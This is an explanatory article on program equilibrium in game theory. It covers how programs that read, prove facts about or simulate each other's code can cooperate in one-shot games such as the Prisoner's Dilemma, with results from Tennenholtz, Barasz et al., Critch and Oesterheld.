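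Kalai and colleagues' solution is a lottery that neither player controls. In a simple version, each player picks 1 or 2 at random and attaches the number to an otherwise identical contract. If the numbers match, player 1 gets its preferred outcome, and if they differ, player 2 does. As long as one player picks at random, the other can't shift the odds. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any two-player game, a single set of commitment devices using lotteries of this kind is enough to reach every individually rational payoff, including those that require the players to coordinate their randomising.

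Their devices are also voluntary. A player may decline to use one and choose an action in the base game instead, and no device can respond to which action that player chose. The devices don't have to be software. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer who cooperates with lawyers of the same type and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers can recognise each other's type, hiring such a lawyer is never worse for either spouse than the alternatives.

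### What a single comment can do

If both principals choose CliqueBot but one adds a comment to the code, both programs defect because their code no longer matches, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld mentions that an extra space would also make them defect, as would writing the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Howard saw that this could divide a population into types that are almost identical but cooperate only with their own type, which he called "scarcely unknown in the real world".

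In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mismatch leaves each principal with 1, the same as without the scheme. In Chicken it can be far worse, because if each program Dares whenever the texts differ, a stray comment in one makes both Dare, and each principal gets −9.

The proof of the folk theorem uses the harshest punishment because that works for every target outcome, but a much milder one is enough to sustain mutual swerving. If the program instead plays Chicken's randomised equilibrium when the texts differ, Daring with probability 1/6, a deviator gets at most 8/3 on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual swerving. Two programs that mismatch by accident also average 8/3 each. To sustain a lopsided outcome that gives one player only 1, however, the other player's program has to Dare for certain when the texts differ.

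Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. This answers the objection that two identical programs are one individual playing against itself. He also noted that two different programs could recognise each other. The economist Mikio Nakayama generalised Howard's program to one that recognises a whole class of similar programs. But someone still has to specify which differences are harmless, and a program with a careless test can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway. Later approaches use proof or simulation to examine what the other program does instead of how it is written.

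### Too many equilibria

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If one program always defects, no program can get more than 1 against it, so always defecting is a best reply. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every base-game equilibrium in which players don't randomise is also a program equilibrium.

This equilibrium is easier to escape than the one in the base game, though. A principal that expects its co-player to defect unconditionally gets 1 whether it submits CliqueBot or an unconditional defector, so it loses nothing by trying CliqueBot. If the other principal happens to submit the same text, both get 3. In the base game, a player that cooperates with a defector loses a point.

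The greater difficulty is agreeing on which text to submit. As in repeated games, the folk theorem allows lopsided outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could have player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate only a third of the time, for payoffs of 1 and about 3.67. Principals who want different outcomes will write different texts, and their programs will then punish each other. Which outcome they would or should choose is a separate problem, but when programs cooperate only with identical code, even two principals who want the same outcome must write exactly the same text.

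Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with many contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine this happening without communication, but think it fairly likely if the buyer and seller can talk, even if nothing they say is binding. So the programs cooperate without communicating, but their principals will usually need to have talked first or copied the program from the same place.

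### Is the code that you read the code that runs?

CliqueBot can cooperate without a promise from its co-player, provided that the code it reads is the code that runs and nobody can swap that code afterwards. Otherwise, a principal that displays CliqueBot but runs a program that defects gets 4 instead of 3 against an honest co-player. This is the same temptation to defect as in the original game, except that the principal now acts on it by displaying false code.

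The check doesn't have to catch every swap. Suppose a swap goes unnoticed with probability $s$, and otherwise the co-player sees the real code and defects. Cheating then gives an average payoff of $4s+(1-s)=1+3s$, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation only if $s$ is above 2/3. With these payoffs, a check that catches more than a third of swaps makes cheating worse than cooperating.

Tennenholtz builds the assurance into his model by having both principals submit their programs to a shared computer, which compares the texts and runs them. He acknowledges that this resembles a mediator, but each program determines its own response to the other. He also notes that the computer need not have the authority to carry out the actions the programs select. If it doesn't, something else has to stop a principal from ignoring the action its program selected. Without any such mechanism, the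 principals could only report what their programs do, and Wärneryd points out that they would then have a reason to lie.

Published rules meet some of the requirements. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs in this sense, and Oesterheld's example is a government policy of not negotiating with terrorists. Outsiders can read such rules, but the people who apply them may be able to reinterpret or amend them once the other side has acted. A contract enforceable in court is more binding, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts don't specify every case and are costly to enforce.

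Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain and run by its network, come closer to the shared computer. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) relates program equilibrium to the Ethereum blockchain, where smart contracts can inspect each other. The network runs the same code that others can read, and a contract that holds money can pay it out without further approval from its principal. But a contract can bind its principal only in matters it controls, such as that money. Some contracts also pass their work to a second contract that the owner can replace, so a reader would have to check for this too.

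Shared model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, guarantee much less, because either principal can usually change its agent's instructions at any time. An agent often can't inspect the other's weights either. Duclaux and colleagues note that outsiders may only be able to query a deployed model, or may know only that two agents belong to the same model family.

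There are several technical schemes for establishing what code an agent is really running. A publisher's digital signature shows where code came from. However, *VET Your Agent* (2025) points out that a dishonest host can still substitute another program, forge the agent's outputs or tamper with its inputs. For example, the host could show an honest CliqueBot a false copy of its co-player's code. A stronger method is to run the agent in a protected part of a processor, which can provide evidence of exactly which code is running there. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) stresses that this evidence alone won't reassure anyone who doesn't know what the code does, which is a problem when the code is a trade secret.

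An identical-code program largely avoids this problem because it only needs to recognise its own code. It can do so without understanding the code, by comparing a short fingerprint computed from each program. This works even for neural networks, which are too large for one another to read.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes using the program file as the agent's identity, together with a cryptographic proof that an output came from running that file on given inputs. If anyone modifies the program, the proof fails. This would detect a swapped program, but it would also make two programs stop cooperating if one principal fixed a minor bug in its copy and the other didn't.

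## How can proofs let programs cooperate with partners that are not copies?

If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, a single extra space in its partner's source code will make it defect, even against a partner that would have cooperated. A program can avoid this if it can prove a theorem about what its co-player will do.

A proof here is a finite string of symbols that starts from fixed axioms and follows fixed rules, so a computer can check it step by step. The axioms are usually those of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers. PA can also describe programs, because programs and their runs can be encoded as numbers. "Program X cooperates when it reads program Y" then becomes a statement about numbers, which PA may or may not be able to prove.

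*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program named FairBot, which cooperates if PA can prove that its co-player will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, the proof is easy and FairBot cooperates. Against DefectBot, which always defects, no such proof exists as long as PA proves only true statements, so FairBot defects. This is the simplest version of the idea, but FairBot may have to look through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer could do.

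### Two FairBots in a circle

FairBot's behaviour against another FairBot is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Mutual cooperation would be consistent if each could find a proof, and mutual defection also seems consistent if neither could.

Most people expect the programs to defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question. All of them got it wrong at first, as Critch had. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* reports that around 95% of about 100 computer science students and faculty at later talks predicted defection. They mostly reasoned that the first program would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on forever.

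In fact, both FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $\Box\varphi$ stand for the sentence "PA has a proof of $\varphi$". PA can express this sentence because proofs, like programs, have encodings as numbers. Let $\text{PA}\vdash\varphi$ mean that PA really does have a proof of $\varphi$. Löb's theorem is then:

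$$\text{If}\quad \text{PA}\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\quad\text{then}\quad \text{PA}\vdash\varphi.$$

The condition requires PA to prove that if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway. For example, if $\varphi$ is the false sentence $0=1$, the condition requires PA to prove that PA is free of contradictions. If PA could prove that, it could also prove $0=1$. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

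For the two FairBots, let $A$ be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and $B$ the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, and PA can verify this from their code:

$$\text{PA}\vdash(\Box A\rightarrow B)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{PA}\vdash(\Box B\rightarrow A).$$

A proof that both cooperate contains a proof that each does. Therefore

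$$\text{PA}\vdash\Box(A\wedge B)\rightarrow(\Box A\wedge\Box B)\rightarrow(A\wedge B).$$

This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "both cooperate" as $\varphi$. So PA proves that both cooperate, each FairBot finds a proof, and both do cooperate.

This proof comes from the argument behind Löb's theorem, which uses a sentence $\Psi$ that refers to itself: "If PA proves this sentence, then both programs cooperate." The argument runs as follows.

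1. Suppose PA proves $\Psi$. PA can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it has proved $\Psi$. Putting these together, it proves that both programs cooperate.
2. If PA proves that both programs cooperate, they find the proof and cooperate.
3. So if PA proves $\Psi$, both programs cooperate. But this is just what $\Psi$ asserts, so steps 1 and 2 are a proof of $\Psi$, and PA can carry them out.
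4. Since PA proves $\Psi$, both programs cooperate.

The proof relies only on the fact that a proof of cooperation would cause cooperation. It doesn't have to follow the endless chain of each program reasoning about the other, and neither program has to go first. The same argument doesn't work for defection, because FairBot doesn't respond to proofs of defection.

### What FairBot protects and what it gives away

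No program can exploit FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its co-player cooperates, so if PA proves only truths about these programs, the co-player cooperates whenever FairBot does. With the same payoffs as before, FairBot never gets 0 and its co-player never gets 4. Two FairBots get 3 each, so neither principal can gain by submitting a different program, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

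This equilibrium is much less fragile than one that requires identical texts. FairBots cooperate even if their principals write them in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, provided both include a common core strong enough for the argument above. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter account of the same work by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, emphasises that the principals don't need to coordinate beforehand. They don't have to agree on a text, though each still has to choose a program that responds to proofs of cooperation.

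FairBot does miss an opportunity against CooperateBot, where it gets 3 by cooperating and could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if two things hold:

1. PA proves that the co-player cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the co-player defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with an extra axiom stating that PA is free of contradictions. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot passes both, and so does another PrudentBot. The four programs get these payoffs, with the row program's first:

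| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| DefectBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The extra axiom is necessary because FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot when they find no proof that it cooperates. Proving that they defect therefore requires proving that PA has no proof of the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates". This requires knowing that PA is free of contradictions, which PA can't prove about itself. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests, it could never confirm that another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and the two would defect against each other.

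Exploiting a CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, may seem unkind. Barasz and colleagues respond with a joke example in which you have a cold and could go out, infecting your friends and helping the virus spread. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by going out. If you did care about the virus, your payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same is true for a principal who cares about the people behind a CooperateBot.

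*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* suggests that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. DefectBots do well only against programs they can exploit, and FairBots do not exploit those programs.

### What holds for all programs of this kind

FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent chooses its action based only on whether certain statements can be proved. These statements can be about what its co-player does against it or against simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot.

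The outcome between any two modal agents is well defined, and a short computer program can work it out, even though the agents themselves would need unlimited computing power. Modal agents treat two co-players alike if PA proves that the two always behave alike. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own, is therefore not a modal agent.

PrudentBot cannot avoid using a third party. Suppose a modal agent considers only what its co-player does against it and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, and so does CooperateBot. The agent cannot distinguish the two, so it has to cooperate with both. To tell them apart, it must check how they act against another agent.

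Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining the best modal agent. One is that a program can reward or punish any behaviour. Their TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 3 against it while FairBot and PrudentBot each get 1. If two modal agents ever act differently towards the same modal agent, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Another obstacle is that some programs are too slow to predict. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with some sufficiently slow variant of FairBot.

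A third obstacle is that considering only modal agents makes JustBot look as safe as FairBot, when it is less safe. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, but a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can.

Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is probably good enough in practice, because programs like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. This is an informal judgement, and a hostile principal could write a TrollBot on purpose. They also acknowledge that their results don't extend neatly to games with several good outcomes, where the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot still face a coordination or bargaining problem.

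### Fitting the proof into a budget

A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch limited FairBot to proofs of at most $k$ characters. FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious that Löb's theorem still helps, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than $k$ characters.

Let $\Box_k\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, and let $p(k)$ be a statement about programs with budget $k$, such as "two FairBots with budget $k$ cooperate". In a simplified form, Critch's bounded version of the theorem is:

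$$\text{If}\ \vdash\forall k\,\big(\Box_k\,p(k)\rightarrow p(k)\big),\ \text{then for some}\ \hat{k},\ \vdash\forall k>\hat{k}\;\,p(k).$$

It works because a single proof can cover every budget. Applying that proof to a particular budget of $k$ characters mainly requires writing down the number $k$, which takes far fewer than $k$ characters. A budget of a billion characters takes ten digits to write. The full proof therefore grows much more slowly than the budget and eventually fits inside it.

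Critch proves that any two programs, even if they are not copies, cooperate if their budgets are large enough and each always cooperates when its search limit is long enough to include a proof that the other will cooperate. The limit must allow longer proofs when the other program's code is long.

But nobody knows how large the budgets have to be. *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem. The existing proof shows only that cooperation is possible, and a solution with explicit numbers would let a principal plan for the budget it requires.

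Searching for a proof can also take too long. The simplest method is to try every string in alphabetical order, but with 100 characters to choose from, there are $10^{100}$ strings of length 50 alone. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* points out that the order of the search doesn't affect the theorem. If the programs happened to try the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on how each principal wrote their program, so there is a trade-off between speed and tolerance of differences between programs.

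### The trusting programs defect

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, gives the limited FairBot a new name, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and compares it with its opposite, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Later work calls them DupocBot and CupodBot.

CupodBot seems nicer than DupocBot, which is more suspicious. CupodBot defects only after proving that its co-player will defect, so it never exploits anyone. One would therefore expect two CupodBots to cooperate and two DupocBots to defect.

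With large budgets, two DupocBots instead cooperate by the argument above, and two CupodBots defect by the same argument. A proof that both CupodBots defect would cause both to defect, so by the bounded theorem there is such a proof, and they find it. With a small budget they would miss it and cooperate. Likewise, a CupodBot with a budget of 10 characters can't prove anything useful about DefectBot, so it cooperates and gets exploited. A billion characters is plenty to prove that DefectBot defects, so CupodBot defects too.

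The paper suggests that organisations might behave in a similar way. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure it will defect. If they then open their books to each other, each may become confident that the other will defect, and so both defect. An organisation that expects to become more transparent should therefore first adopt a policy of cooperating when it can verify that the other side will. This is only an analogy, because the members of organisations don't search for proofs.

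The result extends to two other variants. The first cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my co-player cooperates". Programs of this type cooperate with each other and with DupocBot, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The second variant cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove that its co-player cooperates with at least that probability. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least $2q-1$, or $q^2$ if their randomness is independent. At $q=0.9$, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

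Even specialists can get these match-ups wrong. The paper also describes a program, meant to defend itself against exploiters, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my co-player defects". Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, this program defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does, but the paper gives as an easy exercise that it cooperates with CooperateBot. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so if the program defects, "if I cooperate, my co-player defects" is true even when the co-player is CooperateBot. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

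### DupocBot against CupodBot

The 2022 paper left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. DupocBot is never exploited, so it can't cooperate while CupodBot defects. Of the three remaining outcomes, the paper conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The two programs need not do opposite things, even though they look like mirror images with C and D swapped, because the swap doesn't extend to the proof system they both use. If a proof about cooperating were slightly longer than the corresponding proof about defecting, one program might find its proof within the budget while the other ran out.

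In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by designing a proof system that is symmetric between the two actions, C and D. Its only axiom about the actions is that one is the number 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They also had sentences refer to programs in a way that ensures swapping C and D in a sentence swaps them inside the programs it mentions. Swapping C and D throughout any valid proof then gives another valid proof of the same length.

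DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping C and D in that sentence also turns each program into the other, so the sentence becomes "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove. By this symmetry, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, contradicting DupocBot's proof that CupodBot cooperates. So both fail, and by default DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

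This holds for every budget, not just large ones, but only for proof systems with this symmetry. Together with the earlier results, it gives these payoffs for large budgets:

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| CupodBot | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

A principal choosing between these two programs does better with DupocBot whatever the other principal chooses. The same kind of reasoning that leads both players to defect in the base game here leads both principals to choose DupocBot, and the two programs cooperate.

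### What the computer has checked and what is still open

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote out their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They designed the definitions and main statements, and language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer, which the 2022 paper had assumed in a stronger form. Lean checks every step, so the agents' involvement doesn't make the results less reliable. A reader still has to trust that the ten basic definitions describe the intended programs.

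These results come from Lean proofs about what the programs would do, not from running the proof searches, which would take far too long. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

One of the nine pits DupocBot against a program that defects if it finds a proof that its co-player is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. This program cooperates with DupocBot only because its search fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove, within $k$ characters, that the program's search of up to $k$ characters finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can't always fit within the limit. Here it can fit only if their proof system can prove in about $n$ symbols that it has no contradiction of length $n$, and nobody knows whether it can. If the proof doesn't fit, DupocBot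 defects against a cooperator and gets 4.

The same problem affects PrudentBot. The unlimited version could use a stronger proof system to confirm that its co-player defects against DefectBot, but Duclaux and colleagues' limited version has only its budget for proof search. It still defects against CooperateBot, as intended. Whether two of these PrudentBots cooperate depends on the unsolved problem of whether proofs that a search fails fit within the budget. If they don't, the PrudentBots defect against each other and against DupocBot. DupocBot is less discriminating, but it certainly cooperates with other DupocBots when budgets are large.

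Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, including DupocBot but not PrudentBot, in which the more successful programs became more common. When they assumed that proofs of failure don't fit, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. CooperateBot survived in 962 of them, which fits the worry that programs like FairBot do nothing to remove it. The results depend somewhat on which programs take part. The share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5% when the researchers added two programs that each cooperated with everyone except one particular proof-searcher.

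### Can this work for neural networks?

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". The results depend on a perfectly reliable exchange of code and on enormous computations. Neural networks pose a further, more basic problem.

A neural network is a program, so its output on a given input is a mathematical fact that one could in principle prove by writing out the whole calculation. But Löb's argument requires a different kind of fact, that the network will cooperate if there is a proof that its co-player cooperates. This is obvious from FairBot's code but not from a language model's weights, even if the model reliably behaves that way in tests.

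*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* is more optimistic. It argues that the theorems need only general abilities that any highly general reasoner is likely to have, such as deriving beliefs from other beliefs and reasoning about how much effort those derivations take. But even if two language models both understood Löb's theorem perfectly, each would still need grounds for believing that the other would act on it.

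One way around this is to let the network search for proofs but not make the decision. A principal could submit a short program that cooperates only if a checker accepts a proof that the co-player cooperates, and use a language model to suggest proofs. The checker would reject bad suggestions, so nobody would have to trust the model. The Lean project shows that language models can already write long formal proofs. However, a model may miss a proof that exists, so the existence of a proof would no longer guarantee that the program cooperates. The program could always try certain standard proofs first, but then the principals would need to have similar ones in mind. The method also works only if the short program controls the action, as it might when releasing a payment. A claim that an agent will negotiate in good faith is much harder to state as a theorem.

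Agents could also use degrees of confidence instead of proof. *Math for AI safety* points to logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. An agent could use this method to estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate. But the agent would lose FairBot's guarantee, since an agent that cooperates when it is 90% confident will sometimes be exploited.

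Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, do without proofs altogether. In their simplest model, each player $i$ chooses a number $\theta_i$, and cooperates with probability

$$p_i=\sigma(\theta_i+\gamma\,\theta_j),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the other player's number, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Starting near even odds, the players move towards cooperation if $\gamma$ is above a threshold and towards defection if it is below.

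With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 1/3. This is the same threshold as for an evidential decision theorist facing an imperfect copy, but here a player's number actually affects what the other player does.

In this model, though, the rules make players responsive, so a player can't choose to ignore the other's number. Todorov and colleagues tried a version with small neural networks that could learn how strongly to respond. Networks that started out responsive enough reached cooperation, but those that started with no responsiveness didn't reliably learn it.

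## Can programs do the same by simulating each other?

A program that can't prove anything about its co-player may still be able to run the co-player's program and see what it does. A principal could therefore submit a simple copier, which runs the co-player's program with the copier as its input and then takes the same action.

A program that runs the other program and copies its move can bring about cooperation if the principals submit their programs one after the other. As Oesterheld told Filan, a principal who knows that the other has already submitted such a copier does best to submit a program that cooperates. But if both submit copiers, each runs the other in an endless loop and neither ever acts. Two FairBots avoid a similar loop through Löb's theorem, but the theorem doesn't help programs that only run each other.

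### A small chance of cooperating at once

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the circle with a program named ε-grounded FairBot, which has two rules:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the co-player.
2. Otherwise, run the co-player's program with this program as its input, and copy the result.

Suppose programs A and B both follow these rules with ε = 0.1. A has a 90% chance of running B. If it does, the simulated B makes its own random draw and has a 90% chance of running A in turn. If this second, simulated A draws the 10% case, it cooperates at once. The simulated B copies it and cooperates, and then the real A copies the simulated B and cooperates. The real B goes through a separate chain of simulations, which may be longer or shorter. Every chain ends with a program that cooperates outright, so both real programs always cooperate.

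A chain contains exactly $n$ simulations with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n\varepsilon$. The average number of simulations is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, or roughly $1/\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The probability that a chain goes on forever is zero.

### When defecting doesn't pay

Suppose a principal submits a program that defects against ε-grounded FairBot with probability $d$. ε-grounded FairBot then defects with probability $(1-\varepsilon)d$, because it copies the defection unless it cooperates outright. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player gains 1 by defecting and gains 3 if its co-player cooperates. The principal's average payoff is therefore

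$$d+3\,\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)d\big]\;=\;3-(2-3\varepsilon)\,d.$$

If ε is below 2/3, any amount of defection lowers this payoff. At exactly 2/3, defecting makes no difference. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium as long as ε is at most 2/3.

A program can't get around this by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in reality, because it receives the same input in both cases. If it decides at random, the simulated run makes a fresh draw with the same odds.

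The choice of ε involves a trade-off between running time and protection against defectors:

| ε | Average simulations when two ε-grounded FairBots meet | DefectBot's payoff against ε-grounded FairBot | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

Unlike FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot can be exploited, but only in a fraction ε of encounters. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses a program with a different form of generosity, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than the probability it expects of its co-player, and points out that this program is not a best response to itself. A co-player could defect with probability ε and the program would still always cooperate, giving the co-player an average payoff of 3 + ε. ε-grounded FairBot doesn't allow this, because it defects more often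 whenever its co-player does.

### A repeated game inside a single decision

ε-grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and copying a simulated action corresponds to a later one.

Oesterheld generalises this to other two-player games. A principal specifies what the program does with probability ε, and how it otherwise responds to the co-player's simulated action. Any strategy for a repeated game that depends only on the co-player's last move can be turned into such a program, and it keeps properties such as how exploitable it is. For example, tit for tat loses only the first round to a constant defector, and ε-grounded FairBot loses to one only with probability ε.

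The method has a weakness in some games, such as Chicken. Suppose a program swerves with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies its simulated co-player. A co-player that always Dares averages −7.6 against it, so constant Daring is strongly deterred. But a co-player that Dares only 1% of the time averages about 3.001, slightly more than the 3 from mutual swerving. It gains 2 about 1% of the time, when it Dares and the program swerves, and loses 2 about 0.9% of the time, when the program Dares and it swerves. The co-player's simulated and real moves are drawn separately, so the program rarely Dares at the same time as the co-player, and the crash that should deter Daring almost never happens.

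### Three or more players

With three players, a program would ideally simulate both of the others. But each of those simulations would start two more, and so on. If each program has a probability ε of 0.1 of cooperating without simulating anyone, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so they multiply faster than they stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that the probability of ever finishing is then at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 1/9. Raising ε to 1/2 or more solves this, but the programs then cooperate without simulating at least half the time.

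Sometimes each program needs to simulate only one other player. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where a cooperator gives everyone 1 and a defector keeps 2, each program can simulate one of the others at random and copy its move. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. This works because defecting punishes everybody, so nobody needs to know who defected first. It fails if the punishment has to target a particular player, because a program that simulates only one co-player and sees it defect can't tell whether that player defected first or was punishing someone else.

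Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below ε, so each program acts as if three rounds had already taken place. To reconstruct round one, it runs every program, including its own, on the list with the first three numbers removed. That list starts with 0.04, so the simulated programs act immediately. Removing two numbers gives round two, and removing one gives round three. Every simulation stops by the time it reaches 0.04, however many players there are.

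Each program can now respond to the whole simulated history, for example by punishing whoever defected first. As in a repeated game with no known last round, a program can't determine whether more rounds will follow. With this method, simulating programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than its floor. This result almost matches Tennenholtz's folk theorem for programs that compare texts, and goes further by including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their randomising.

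The simulations still repeat a lot of work, because reconstructing round three means reconstructing rounds one and two again. For small ε the average running time is infinite, even though the programs always finish. But each round has only as many distinct simulations as there are players, so a program that stores its results can finish in a reasonable time.

The principals also have to agree on where the random numbers come from. Each could put a random number in their program and have the programs combine them, much as in Kalai and colleagues' lottery. If the principals choose different values of ε, the programs still halt but no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game.

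Another condition is that programs get punished for basing their actions on private random numbers, which could hide a deviation. Filan thought this would be hard to agree on, since how a player uses its own random numbers might seem to be its own business. Oesterheld agreed that this was reasonable and gave the example of a program that has to choose a password, which everyone else could work out if the program used the public numbers.

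### What is lost without shared random numbers

If each program has only its own random numbers, its simulations may turn out quite differently from its partners'. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one runs off with the gold while the others cooperate, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can prevent this if each hires a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer has no effect on a pirate who runs off.

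With shared numbers, the two honest pirates' programs simulate the same theft and both hire a lawyer. With private numbers, one may simulate a theft while the other simulates everyone cooperating, so only one hires a lawyer, which achieves nothing. A pirate who runs off three quarters of the time can average more than 10.6 against the ε-grounded programs, whichever punishment they use. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs whose only information about each other comes from simulation can sustain full cooperation here, leaving aside programs that punish by running forever. Programs that compare texts could sustain it, but they don't tolerate differences in code as simulation-based programs do.

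Even with two players, a single simulation may not be enough. In a trust game from the same paper, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives $6 and can either keep everything or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulated player returns the $4. If player 2 keeps everything a quarter of the time, it averages $2.25, which is more than the $2 it gets by always returning the $4. But if player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return the $4, player 2's average falls to about $1.69. Player 2 then can't do better than always returning the $4, however often it keeps everything. A program that always returns the $4 doesn't need to simulate player 1's, so the two programs don't end up simulating each other endlessly.

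None of this is a problem if each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here has this structure, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 3. In such games, the effect of a punishment depends only on how often it happens, not on whether it coincides with the offence. Cooper and colleagues prove that private numbers are then enough to sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising separately, provided everyone gets more than their floor. For other games, nobody has yet worked out exactly which payoffs simulating programs can sustain without shared numbers.

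### When programs of different kinds meet

Principals who work separately may choose different methods, so it matters whether a program that simulates will cooperate with one that looks for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that it usually does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

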